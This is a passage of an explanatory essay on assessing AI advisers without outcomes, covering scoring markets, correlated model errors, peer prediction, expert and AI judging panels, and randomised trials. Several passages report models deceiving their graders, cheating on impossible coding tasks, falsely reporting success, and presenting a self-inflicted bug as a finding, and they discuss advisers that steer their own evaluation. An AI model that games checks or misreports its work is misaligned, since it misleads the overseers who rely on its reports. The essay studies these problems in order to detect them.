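If a participant raises the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and the last forecast is 0.7, she earns 0.06. If she lowers it to 0.4 instead, she loses 0.10. Anyone who repeats the previous forecast earns nothing, so the participants can't profit by all giving the same empty answer.

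The last participant is a good reference because she has seen everyone else's forecast and has information of her own. But an earlier participant might try to mislead her. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two cautious ones, so someone who believes the probability is 0.6 may be tempted to report 0.8 and hope that later participants follow. The market therefore pays a flat fee to the last few participants and scores only those who forecast well before the end. By the time the last participant forecasts, new information should have outweighed any one person's exaggeration.

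How much new information this takes depends on its quality. Suppose each participant has one piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. By the bound that Srinivasan and colleagues prove, the gap between an earlier participant's belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

0.476 × 0.917ᵏ

where k is the number of later pieces of evidence. To guarantee a gap of no more than one percentage point, k has to be 45. An authority that wanted 20 scored forecasts would then need 65 participants on average. If the evidence were right 90% of the time, 11 later pieces would be enough. These are worst-case figures, so fewer may do in practice. An authority could also put participants it trusts at the end.

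The proof requires the pieces of evidence to be independent given the true answer, so one participant's error must not make another's more likely. Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. Until someone runs them, the market remains a promising theory about people who reason perfectly and start with the same beliefs.

### Settling on evidence instead of opinion

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on evidence that traders submit with their bets. Once an agreed number of pieces has arrived, the market draws the winning option at random, with better odds for options that more of the evidence supports.

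Their main example is a bet on which of several AI models is best at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Suppose traders submit 100 questions, and one model answers 60 correctly while its only rival answers 40. Under one possible setting, the better model has an 88% chance of winning the draw. A single question changes that chance by about two percentage points, so a trader gains little by hiding an unfavorable one. If the model with more correct answers always won, hiding one question could decide a close contest.

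The proposal is theoretical, and it suits test questions better than hospital mergers. Ten papers about the same closed emergency department could count as ten pieces of evidence unless someone filtered them. Hossain and colleagues suggest having an AI model check submissions and letting traders stake money to dispute its verdicts. The authority would get a readable file of evidence, but it would also have another AI judgement to assess. Traders would be betting on what the file will contain, which may differ from the merger's actual effects.

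### Keeping advisers away from their own marks

An adviser may also influence the verdict on its own work. Suppose the authority asks a second AI model to grade the merger memo. If the memo explains at length why waiting times are the right test of a merger, the grader may well adopt that test.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes separating two effects of advice. The memo may shape the decision, which is the purpose of advice. The label is the result or verdict against which the authority scores the adviser. It should come from a source that the memo can influence only through the decision, such as an audit, a hidden test or other advisers' reports.

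Complete separation is hard to achieve, so Della Penna works out how much influence an authority can tolerate. Honest advice remains the adviser's best choice if

m > D + 2Lε

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the gain from honesty: the least that the adviser would lose in expected payment by giving a dishonest report, if the label were completely separate.
- D is the most that the adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, for example by winning a follow-up contract.
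- L is the most that the payment can vary with the label.
- ε is the largest gap between the actual label and the separate one in the probability of any result. It runs from 0 to 1.

The 2 is there because a flawed label can mark an honest report too low and a dishonest one too high.

Suppose the payment ranges from $0 to $10,000 (L = $10,000), honesty is worth at least $1,500 (m) and a follow-up contract is worth $500 (D). If ε is 0.04, the right-hand side is 500 + 2 × 10,000 × 0.04 = $1,300, which is less than m, so honesty is more profitable. If ε is 0.06, the right-hand side rises to $1,700 and the guarantee fails. The authority can restore it by doubling the payment, which doubles m and L but leaves D at $500. If ε is 0.08, the last term alone is $1,600, which is more than m, so no increase in the payment will help. The authority could instead settle a random share of cases, here more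 than 37.5%, with the fully separate label.

Rewarding all advisers according to the joint decision is a poor substitute for separate labels. In a group of 11 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, one adviser's vote determines the majority decision about 10% of the time. In a group of 101, this happens about once in 77,000 decisions, so an adviser loses almost nothing by lying. Scoring each adviser against the majority of the others avoids this problem.

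Even when the condition holds, the separate label could be wrong and advisers could collude. The condition also takes m as given, so the authority still needs a way to reward honesty, such as the scoring rules for decisions described earlier. Della Penna warns that sending separate prompts to one AI model does not make an adviser and a grader independent, because both may have the same biases.

### AI advisers that make the same mistakes

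Methods that use other advisers' reports in place of an outcome require those advisers to have some independent information. Two specialists who trained in different hospitals may come close to meeting this requirement. But AI advisers often learn from much the same text, and two copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers set during training).

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated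 connection, agreed on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with known labels. The models were right about 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence is about

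n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and finds almost no benefit from adding judges after the fifth.

A self-resolving market that needs 45 later pieces of independent evidence is unlikely to get them from such models. The comparison is rough, because these studies measured errors on questions with known answers, not private information about a merger. But the proofs assume that advisers don't share errors. If every AI adviser overlooks the ambulance journeys, their reports will predict one another very well, and all of them will be paid as if they were right.

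Using more varied models makes a panel's judgments somewhat more independent. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim combined six leading models with five smaller, weaker ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. Weaker models can also make better ones look less accurate than they are. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, correct answers from more accurate models counted as wrong wherever they differed from the marking model's answers.

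### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on language models directly. Suppose models A and B answer the same question. A third model, called the expert, estimates how likely B's answer is, first without seeing A's answer and then after reading it. Model A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

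so A does well if its answer helps the expert predict B's.

In the main training experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

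Small experts were often better at detecting deception than large ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert too weak to solve a problem has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more than a stronger expert's. This finding would be very useful if it held for advisers more capable than their assessors. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

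In one of the experiments, which used four copies of a Llama model, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copies higher scores when one copy was deceptive, but gave the deceptive copies higher scores when two or more were. A much smaller expert usually still favoured the honest copies. The researchers' proofs do not cover participants that collude.

How well the method worked also depended on the subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that participants' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. Strategic advice is probably closer to the humanities in this respect. The tests also used only questions whose answers a program could check. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by trying several on questions with known answers,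 but an expert chosen using mathematics questions might do badly on questions about mergers.

### Answers that cannot all be right

An assessor can look for contradictions without knowing which answer is right, as in the earlier comparison of a yearly risk with a ten-year one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that a chess engine far stronger than any person sometimes gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, though a record can't get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record.

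Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied the idea to forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and measured contradictions by how much money a trader could make from them. Suppose an adviser gives a 60% chance that the merged hospital will see fewer than 900 deaths in ten years, and a 60% chance that it will see 900 or more. An adviser willing to bet at those odds would pay $0.60 for a contract on each outcome, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one contract would pay $1, so the adviser would lose $0.20 whatever happened.

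More consistent forecasters in that study also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so a consistency score may help an assessor choose between advisers long before their forecasts resolve. The score cannot confirm any single forecast, because an adviser could be wrong about how many lives a night specialist saves, carry the error through every calculation and never contradict itself. Developers could also train a model to pass the checks without making it better informed. An assessor could also wrongly reject a good adviser for being inconsistent, since the chess engine was inconsistent but played excellently.

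### Advice that ignores the circumstances

Good advice should change when the relevant facts change. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, tested whether AI models change their business advice in this way. They gave seven models seven common dilemmas, each with two options, and asked each model to choose 50 times. Almost all the models preferred distinctive products over low prices, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The models differed substantially on only one dilemma, whether to explore new markets or get more out of existing ones.

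The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with ChatGPT in which they varied the type of organisation, such as a bank, a technology start-up, a healthcare organisation or a non-profit, and described it in either a single phrase or a detailed account. On average, this changed how often ChatGPT chose its usual option by only 11%, and sometimes it chose that option more often.

A similar number of trials varied the wording of the request, for instance by asking for pros and cons or promising a reward. On two of the dilemmas, product strategy and automation, no variation reduced the share by as much as 2%. Wording had a larger effect on the other five, mostly because of the order of the options. Reversing that order made the usual favourite 19% less likely.

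Nobody knows the right answer for these imaginary companies, and one option might be better for most of them, so the preference for distinctive products doesn't prove that the advice was bad. Romasanta and colleagues point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, but two examples don't show how often that strategy is best. The study also forced a choice between two options. When ChatGPT could answer freely, it often recommended doing both, which the researchers consider a separate mistake. The effect of the options' order is harder to defend, because order has no bearing on which option is better.

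The health authority could run both kinds of test on its own adviser in an afternoon. It could swap the order of the options or rename the hospitals, neither of which should change the recommendation. It could also resubmit the case with the hospitals ten minutes apart and then two hours apart, or with ten times as many heart attack patients. If the adviser recommends the merger every time, its recommendation probably doesn't depend on the pages about journey times and patient numbers. If the recommendation does change, the authority still has to judge whether it changes at the right distance.

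## Using expert panels

Swapping the options or moving the hospitals further apart shows the health authority whether its adviser responds to the facts. To find out whether the adviser responds correctly, the authority will probably ask a panel of people who know about hospitals. The panel's verdict stands in for the missing outcome. People often confuse the reliability of such a verdict, which is whether the judges agree with one another, with its validity, which is whether their judgement matches the outcome. The authority can measure reliability within a week, but it can measure validity only where an outcome eventually arrives.

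### How much agreement proves

Imagine that two judges look at 100 pairs of plans and pick the better plan in each pair. They agree on 68 pairs and disagree on 32. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so on average each is right on 16 of those pairs. On the other 68, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time. Their average accuracy is therefore somewhere between 16% and 84%. In general, if judges agree at a rate A, their average accuracy lies between

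(1 − A) ÷ 2 and (1 + A) ÷ 2

When judges often disagree on questions that have a right answer, some of them must often be wrong. But judges can also agree on a wrong answer, so even those who agree every time could be right anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

A narrower estimate requires an assumption, such as that the judges are equally accurate and make independent errors. If each is right with probability a, two judges then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so agreement of 68% would mean that each is right 80% of the time. But judges who trained in the same health system and have read the same persuasive memo are unlikely to make independent errors.

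### Running a panel

Suppose the authority's planners write a rival memo, which recommends keeping both hospitals and sharing one night specialist by video. The authority could compare it with the AI system's memo as follows:

1. Choose judges who have seen how similar decisions turned out, such as cardiologists and ambulance managers from regions that merged hospitals. Leave out anyone whose job depends on the answer.
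2. Hide the source. Put both memos in the same format and at the same length, so that judges can't easily recognise the AI system by its style.
3. Have each judge score both memos alone, on a scale with a written description of each point. Allow ties.
4. Put the judges in pairs to discuss where they differ.
5. Let each judge revise the scores privately.
6. Ask each judge to record how confident they are.
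7. Compare the results with those of judges who took no part in that discussion.

Judges score alone first because someone who has heard a colleague's opinion no longer provides independent evidence. The last step is included because two people who have talked for an hour tend to agree, which may show only that one of them is persuasive. The routine resembles the Delphi method, a technique of repeated rating and feedback that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described at the RAND Corporation in 1962.

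### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

AI safety research has the same problem as the authority, because nobody can quickly tell which project will turn out to matter. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written three proposals for each of 45 questions. The researchers scored each proposal from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one at the level of an experienced full-time researcher.

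Four researchers scored each proposal. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
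|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 65 | 68% |

The researchers' first impressions were barely more reliable than chance, which would produce 50% agreement. Agreement rose clearly only among researchers who had discussed the proposals and also reported strong confidence. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so discussion seems to have done more than reduce noise in the individual scores.

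The filter keeps only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. A team building a test for AI models can discard the rest, but an authority with one merger to decide must decide it even if its judges are not confident.

The 68% is also uncertain. With 65 comparisons, a simple 95% interval runs from about 57% to 79%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons share proposals and judges. Baig and colleagues tried eight combinations of confidence and timing, and 68% was the highest result, so it may be partly due to chance. One researcher supplied about half of the confident preferences, and that person's agreement with others rose only from 59% to 62%.

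Recordings of the discussions help to explain why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. In about a third, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work, problems that a conversation can fix. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and settling these would take an experiment. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and ease, which more discussion may never resolve.

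For their final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Among proposals written for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. They also added pairs from different questions and limited how often any proposal could appear, which gave 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the preferred proposal 77% of the time.

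This figure measures reliability, although Baig and colleagues call it the accuracy of human experts. The "correct" answer for each pair is one researcher's opinion, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of the answers. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

An unreliable panel can also produce a reassuring result by accident. In a separate exercise, the team asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with rewritten human ones, without discussion or confidence ratings. Each side won about half the time, but the judges also agreed with one another only about half the time, so they would probably have produced a draw even if one side had been much better. The draw is therefore weak evidence that the AI system had caught up, and Baig and colleagues rightly attribute it mostly to noise.

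### Agreement in peer review

Conferences and funding bodies have run panels for decades, and a few have tested them. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees separately review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted. A larger repeat in 2021 had similar results.

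Agreement on three quarters of papers sounds respectable, but most submissions fail, so two committees would often agree by chance. If each accepted a random quarter, they would agree on 62.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The conference committees' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.74 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same scale, the safety researchers' first impressions score 0.06 and their confident preferences after discussion score 0.36. The full routine therefore made individual researchers about as consistent as the committees of a leading conference, which is an improvement but not a high standard.

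In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found no agreement among 43 reviewers about which of 25 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with each other. They might have agreed much more if some had been very poor.

The NeurIPS papers' later citations support that explanation. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, checked the citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, but they provide some evidence about the validity of the scores.

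### Ideas before and after someone tried them

A much more direct test of validity is to carry out the ideas that a panel has judged. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this for research on language models in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts who didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each idea rated the AI ideas higher. The researchers then recruited 43 people, who each chose a topic and carried out a randomly assigned idea from it. Of these ideas, 19 came from human experts and 24 from the AI system.

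The participants each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Idea only | After the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
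| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points, while the human ideas' scores fell by 0.05, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The AI ideas also fell further on novelty, excitement and the overall score. A funder who relied on the first panel would have favoured the AI ideas without any benefit.

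One reason, judging by the reviewers' comments, may be that many of them assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote beforehand, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards they could see that some methods barely beat simpler ones, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. Reviewers had also given credit for plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six AI ideas proposed studies with human raters, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring, although leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist.

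A panel reading the hospital memo could easily make the same mistake. If the memo says the merged hospital will recruit enough night specialists, the panel may judge how good the hospital would be with those specialists and forget to ask whether the hospital will be able to recruit them.

Early scores were also poor predictors of which ideas within each group would do well. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after the experiments was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32, so ideas first rated more exciting tended to score slightly lower afterwards.

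These correlations are less damning than they look. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Unreliable scores also make any correlation look weaker. On a standard assumption that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the measured correlation is about

true correlation × √(reliability of early scores × reliability of late scores)

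where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between ideas. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. The study therefore shows that one panel overrated AI ideas relative to human ones, but it can't show that early judgement is worthless.

The study also cannot show that human ideas are better. Human ideas scored higher after the experiments, but the differences were not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. People who worked on AI ideas also spent fewer hours on them, an average of 94 compared with 113, which may explain part of the drop in those ideas' scores. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so results may differ in other fields. The final scores also came from a panel, although its members could see the experimental results.

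The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A current model might produce ideas that hold up in experiments, or ideas that look even better beforehand and fail just as often. We could find out only by running another study of the same kind.

### Errors that reviewers do not see

Panels may overrate AI work in particular, because training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an adviser makes 100 errors in a batch of memos and reviewers catch 80. Training penalises only the errors that reviewers catch. If it removes 95% of those and leaves the rest, the adviser will then make 24 errors, and reviewers will catch 4.

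The advice has improved a great deal, but the reviewers now catch only 17% of its errors, down from 80%. If the authority relied on their old record, it would infer from the 4 errors they found that the memos contained about 5, when they contain 24. In practice, training might also add hidden errors, because a confident claim with little evidence can get more approval than an honest expression of doubt.

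Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to look for. A research agent might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested. The mistake is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human colleagues may never check file names. AI systems also produce far more work than people do, so reviewers have less time for each piece.

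Developers have caught recent models misrepresenting their work in cases where the developers knew the truth in advance. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers knew that any report of success was false, but a panel reading a strategy memo does not know the truth in advance.

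An authority can test its judges by planting errors itself. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them. The authority could remove the ambulance times from a copy of the memo, give that copy to some of the judges and count how many notice. If hardly any do, the judges' approval of the real memo is weak evidence that it is sound. Their approval counts for more if most of them notice, though errors that come from the AI's training may be harder to spot than the ones the authority thought to plant.

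### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on their 92 pairs, giving them the same written guidance the researchers had. The best, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. The others scored between 41% and 59%, which guessing could produce on so few pairs. Companies have since released stronger models. These scores measure agreement with ten researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs could also score badly.

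Some of the models' errors are hard to defend on any view of what makes research good. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of the two proposals in a pair, the most sensitive model's stated probability changed by 25 percentage points on average, although Fable 5's changed by only 4. The models also gave too much weight to the question a proposal answered, even though the instructions were to concentrate on the idea itself. On pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

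Giving models examples of the researchers' past scores did not reliably help. Some models used the examples to infer which techniques a researcher liked or how generously that researcher tended to score. A model could predict a panel's votes quite well this way without any ability to judge research.

An AI judge may also approve too much bad work. In 2025 Suryaansh Jain and colleagues reported that AI judges accepted 96% of valid answers but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones, in a test using feedback on students' programs. Given 100 sound memos and 100 unsound ones, a judge with those rates would approve 96 of the sound memos and more than 75 of the unsound ones. Its approval would raise the chance that a memo was sound from 50% to 56% at most. A rejection would be much more informative, because the judge would reject only four of the sound memos. Newer models may be stricter, so an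 authority should measure both rates on memos with known faults before it uses a model as a judge.

AI judges may also prefer their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could strengthen it. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. The judge's character affected the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. This is limited reassurance, because judging stories is very different from judging strategic advice.

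Using a judge from a different company than the adviser is sensible, but the two are still not independent, because models from different companies share many errors. Removing the adviser's name may not help much, because models can often recognise an author from subtle clues in the text.

Any panel that grades one piece of work at a time, whether its members are people or models, will also miss patterns across many pieces. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) asked nine AI models for new ideas based on the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers. Only 12% of the papers' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas.

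Each of those ideas might look reasonable alone, but a funder who used such a model for every decision would end up with a narrow set of projects. The comparison slightly favors the human ideas, which had all survived peer review, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. An authority could check its adviser for the same problem by giving a panel twenty of the adviser's memos at once.

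### Grading work by an employer's standard

Staff at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave AI models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

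Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every task if a person had submitted it, so that 65% score does not mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

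A reader who saw only the report might have found that result interesting, but the graders recognised it as a mistake because they run such experiments themselves and could look at the set-up. This kind of judgement is more credible than a general impression of quality because anyone can check the limit and count the empty answers.

The second round, in November 2026, again used six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of benchmark results, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee work that an employer would accept.

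The graders were judging their own possible replacements, which may have made them strict. The tasks also come from one small organisation. But Epoch does not seem to have set an impossible standard. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one attempt, and the group now partly automates that work.

### When a panel's verdict is worth having

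In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, described two conditions under which they would both trust it. The field must have patterns regular enough to learn, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with clear feedback. A ward manager who has drawn up night rotas for fifteen years has seen hundreds of them work or fail within weeks. If she says that six specialists cannot cover the merged hospital, the authority should take her seriously.

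Few people have followed even three hospital mergers for ten years, and those who have could not see what would have happened without the merger. When a panel of cardiologists calls a forecast of 60 fewer deaths reasonable, the authority therefore learns only that the forecast is plausible. This helps it reject absurd advice, but an adviser trained on human approval will rarely produce a forecast that sounds absurd, so nearly everything it writes will pass.

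Large differences are also easier to judge than small ones, as the safety researchers' two-point gaps and the rejected NeurIPS papers suggest. A panel can probably tell a competent merger plan from one that leaves the emergency department without staff. If the panel prefers one of two competent plans by a narrow margin, a second panel might well prefer the other.

The authority can learn more from its judges by asking narrower questions. Ambulance managers could assess the journey times and ward managers the rota, so neither group would need to score the whole recommendation. Each judge should also list specific faults. Staff can check an objection such as "these journey times assume an empty road" by the next morning, whereas approval gives the authority little to investigate.

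## Creating the missing comparison with trials and simulations

A panel can tell the health authority how good the merger plan looks, but not what would happen without it. Ordinary use of an adviser doesn't show this either. Researchers can create the missing comparison by deciding at random who gets the advice, carrying out the rejected options as well as the chosen one, or simulating the decision.

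### Deciding at random who gets the advice

In a randomised trial of advice, researchers recruit many people who face similar decisions and let chance decide which of them get the adviser. After some months they compare the two groups:

effect of access = average outcome with the adviser − average outcome without it

Nobody has to grade the advice or even read it, so the method works even when the adviser knows far more than the researchers, as long as the researchers can measure the outcome.

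*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including poultry farms, fast-food joints and cybercafés. After three rounds of surveys in 2023, the researchers gave 322 owners a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually answered their questions with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard business guide, so that being offered help would not by itself explain any difference between the groups. Four more surveys over the next two months recorded everyone's revenue and profit.

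In the final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But it lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, and may have raised it by over 15% among those above the median. Otis and colleagues planned this split in advance. After a correction for testing several results at once, the evidence is stronger for the loss among low performers (p = 0.02) than for the gain among high performers (p = 0.09).

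The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. A statistical model did no better than guessing at telling high performers from low performers, whether it used their questions or the answers they received. The groups differed in what they did next. The average owner received about two dozen suggestions and had to choose among them. Low performers with the assistant were more likely than those without it to report discounts or advertising (about 51% against 39%). High performers tended to report changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

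A small calculation shows how the same advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise profit by 15% and the other half would lower it by 15%. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 9% on average:

0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15 = 9

An owner who picks a good suggestion only 30% of the time loses 6%. A panel that graded the suggestions would give the adviser the same marks however well the owner chose. The value of advice depends on who selects and applies it, so a trial with experienced managers would not show that the same adviser is safe for beginners.

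The explanation is less certain than the result. Owners were not randomly assigned to cut their prices, so the discounts may not have caused the losses. The same discount might also hurt a struggling shop more than a thriving one. If so, low performers needed advice suited to their finances more than they needed better judgement. The owners also reported their own revenue and profit, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

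*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a newer trial, in which researchers randomised guidance on how to use AI instead of the AI system itself. Some of the 515 fast-growing start-ups in the trial learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, and they found 44% more uses for it. They also earned nearly twice as much revenue, according to Buteau in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Revenue varies widely among start-ups, so a few firms could account for much of that gap. Still, the trial fits the Kenyan pattern, in which results depended on what people did with the AI as well as on having it.

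### Better decisions without better outcomes

Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a sick child home without it. Ordinary use provides evidence in the form of stories like hers, which leave out the visits in which the tool made no difference or misled someone. An earlier study of 39,849 visits, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found fewer clinical errors with the tool but no significant difference in how patients said they had fared.

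Researchers then ran a randomised trial with a version built on GPT-4o. They assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to the medical news site ReachMD. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without the tool, ReachMD reports. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes better clinical decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes.

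This isn't good evidence that the tool makes no difference to patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the gap of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the tool could have cut failures by almost a fifth or raised them by more than a third. The true uncertainty is larger because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. A trial would need about 146,000 patients to detect a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.8% with the usual 80% power. The medical reference service epocrates gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for detecting modest gains.

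When about 98% of patients avoid treatment failure anyway, better decisions can do little to improve outcomes. An assessor might then have to rely on the quality of the decisions as a surrogate for patient outcomes. In this case the decisions improved, but nobody yet knows whether patients benefited.

Trials of this kind are still unusual. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that researchers typically evaluate language models in health care retrospectively. A trial takes months, needs hundreds of users or thousands of patients, and withholds the adviser from about half of them. By the time the results come out, developers have usually replaced the model. Trials suit an adviser that many people consult about similar decisions with quick results.

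Policy advice seldom meets those conditions. Suppose a health ministry gave an AI adviser to 30 regional authorities chosen at random and withheld it from 30 others. With 80% power, it could detect only a difference of

2.8 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 0.72 standard deviations

In the 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues estimated the average effect of their assistant at no more than 0.05 standard deviations, with an upper confidence limit of 0.16. The ministry could lower the 0.72 by adjusting for each authority's earlier performance, but probably not by enough. Even a clear success would show only that the adviser helps authorities on average, not that this region should merge its hospitals.

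### Running the rejected experiments

When options are cheap and repeatable, an assessor can try all of them. The adviser ranks the options and forecasts each result. The assessor files the ranking and forecasts, then has someone who has not seen them carry out every option.

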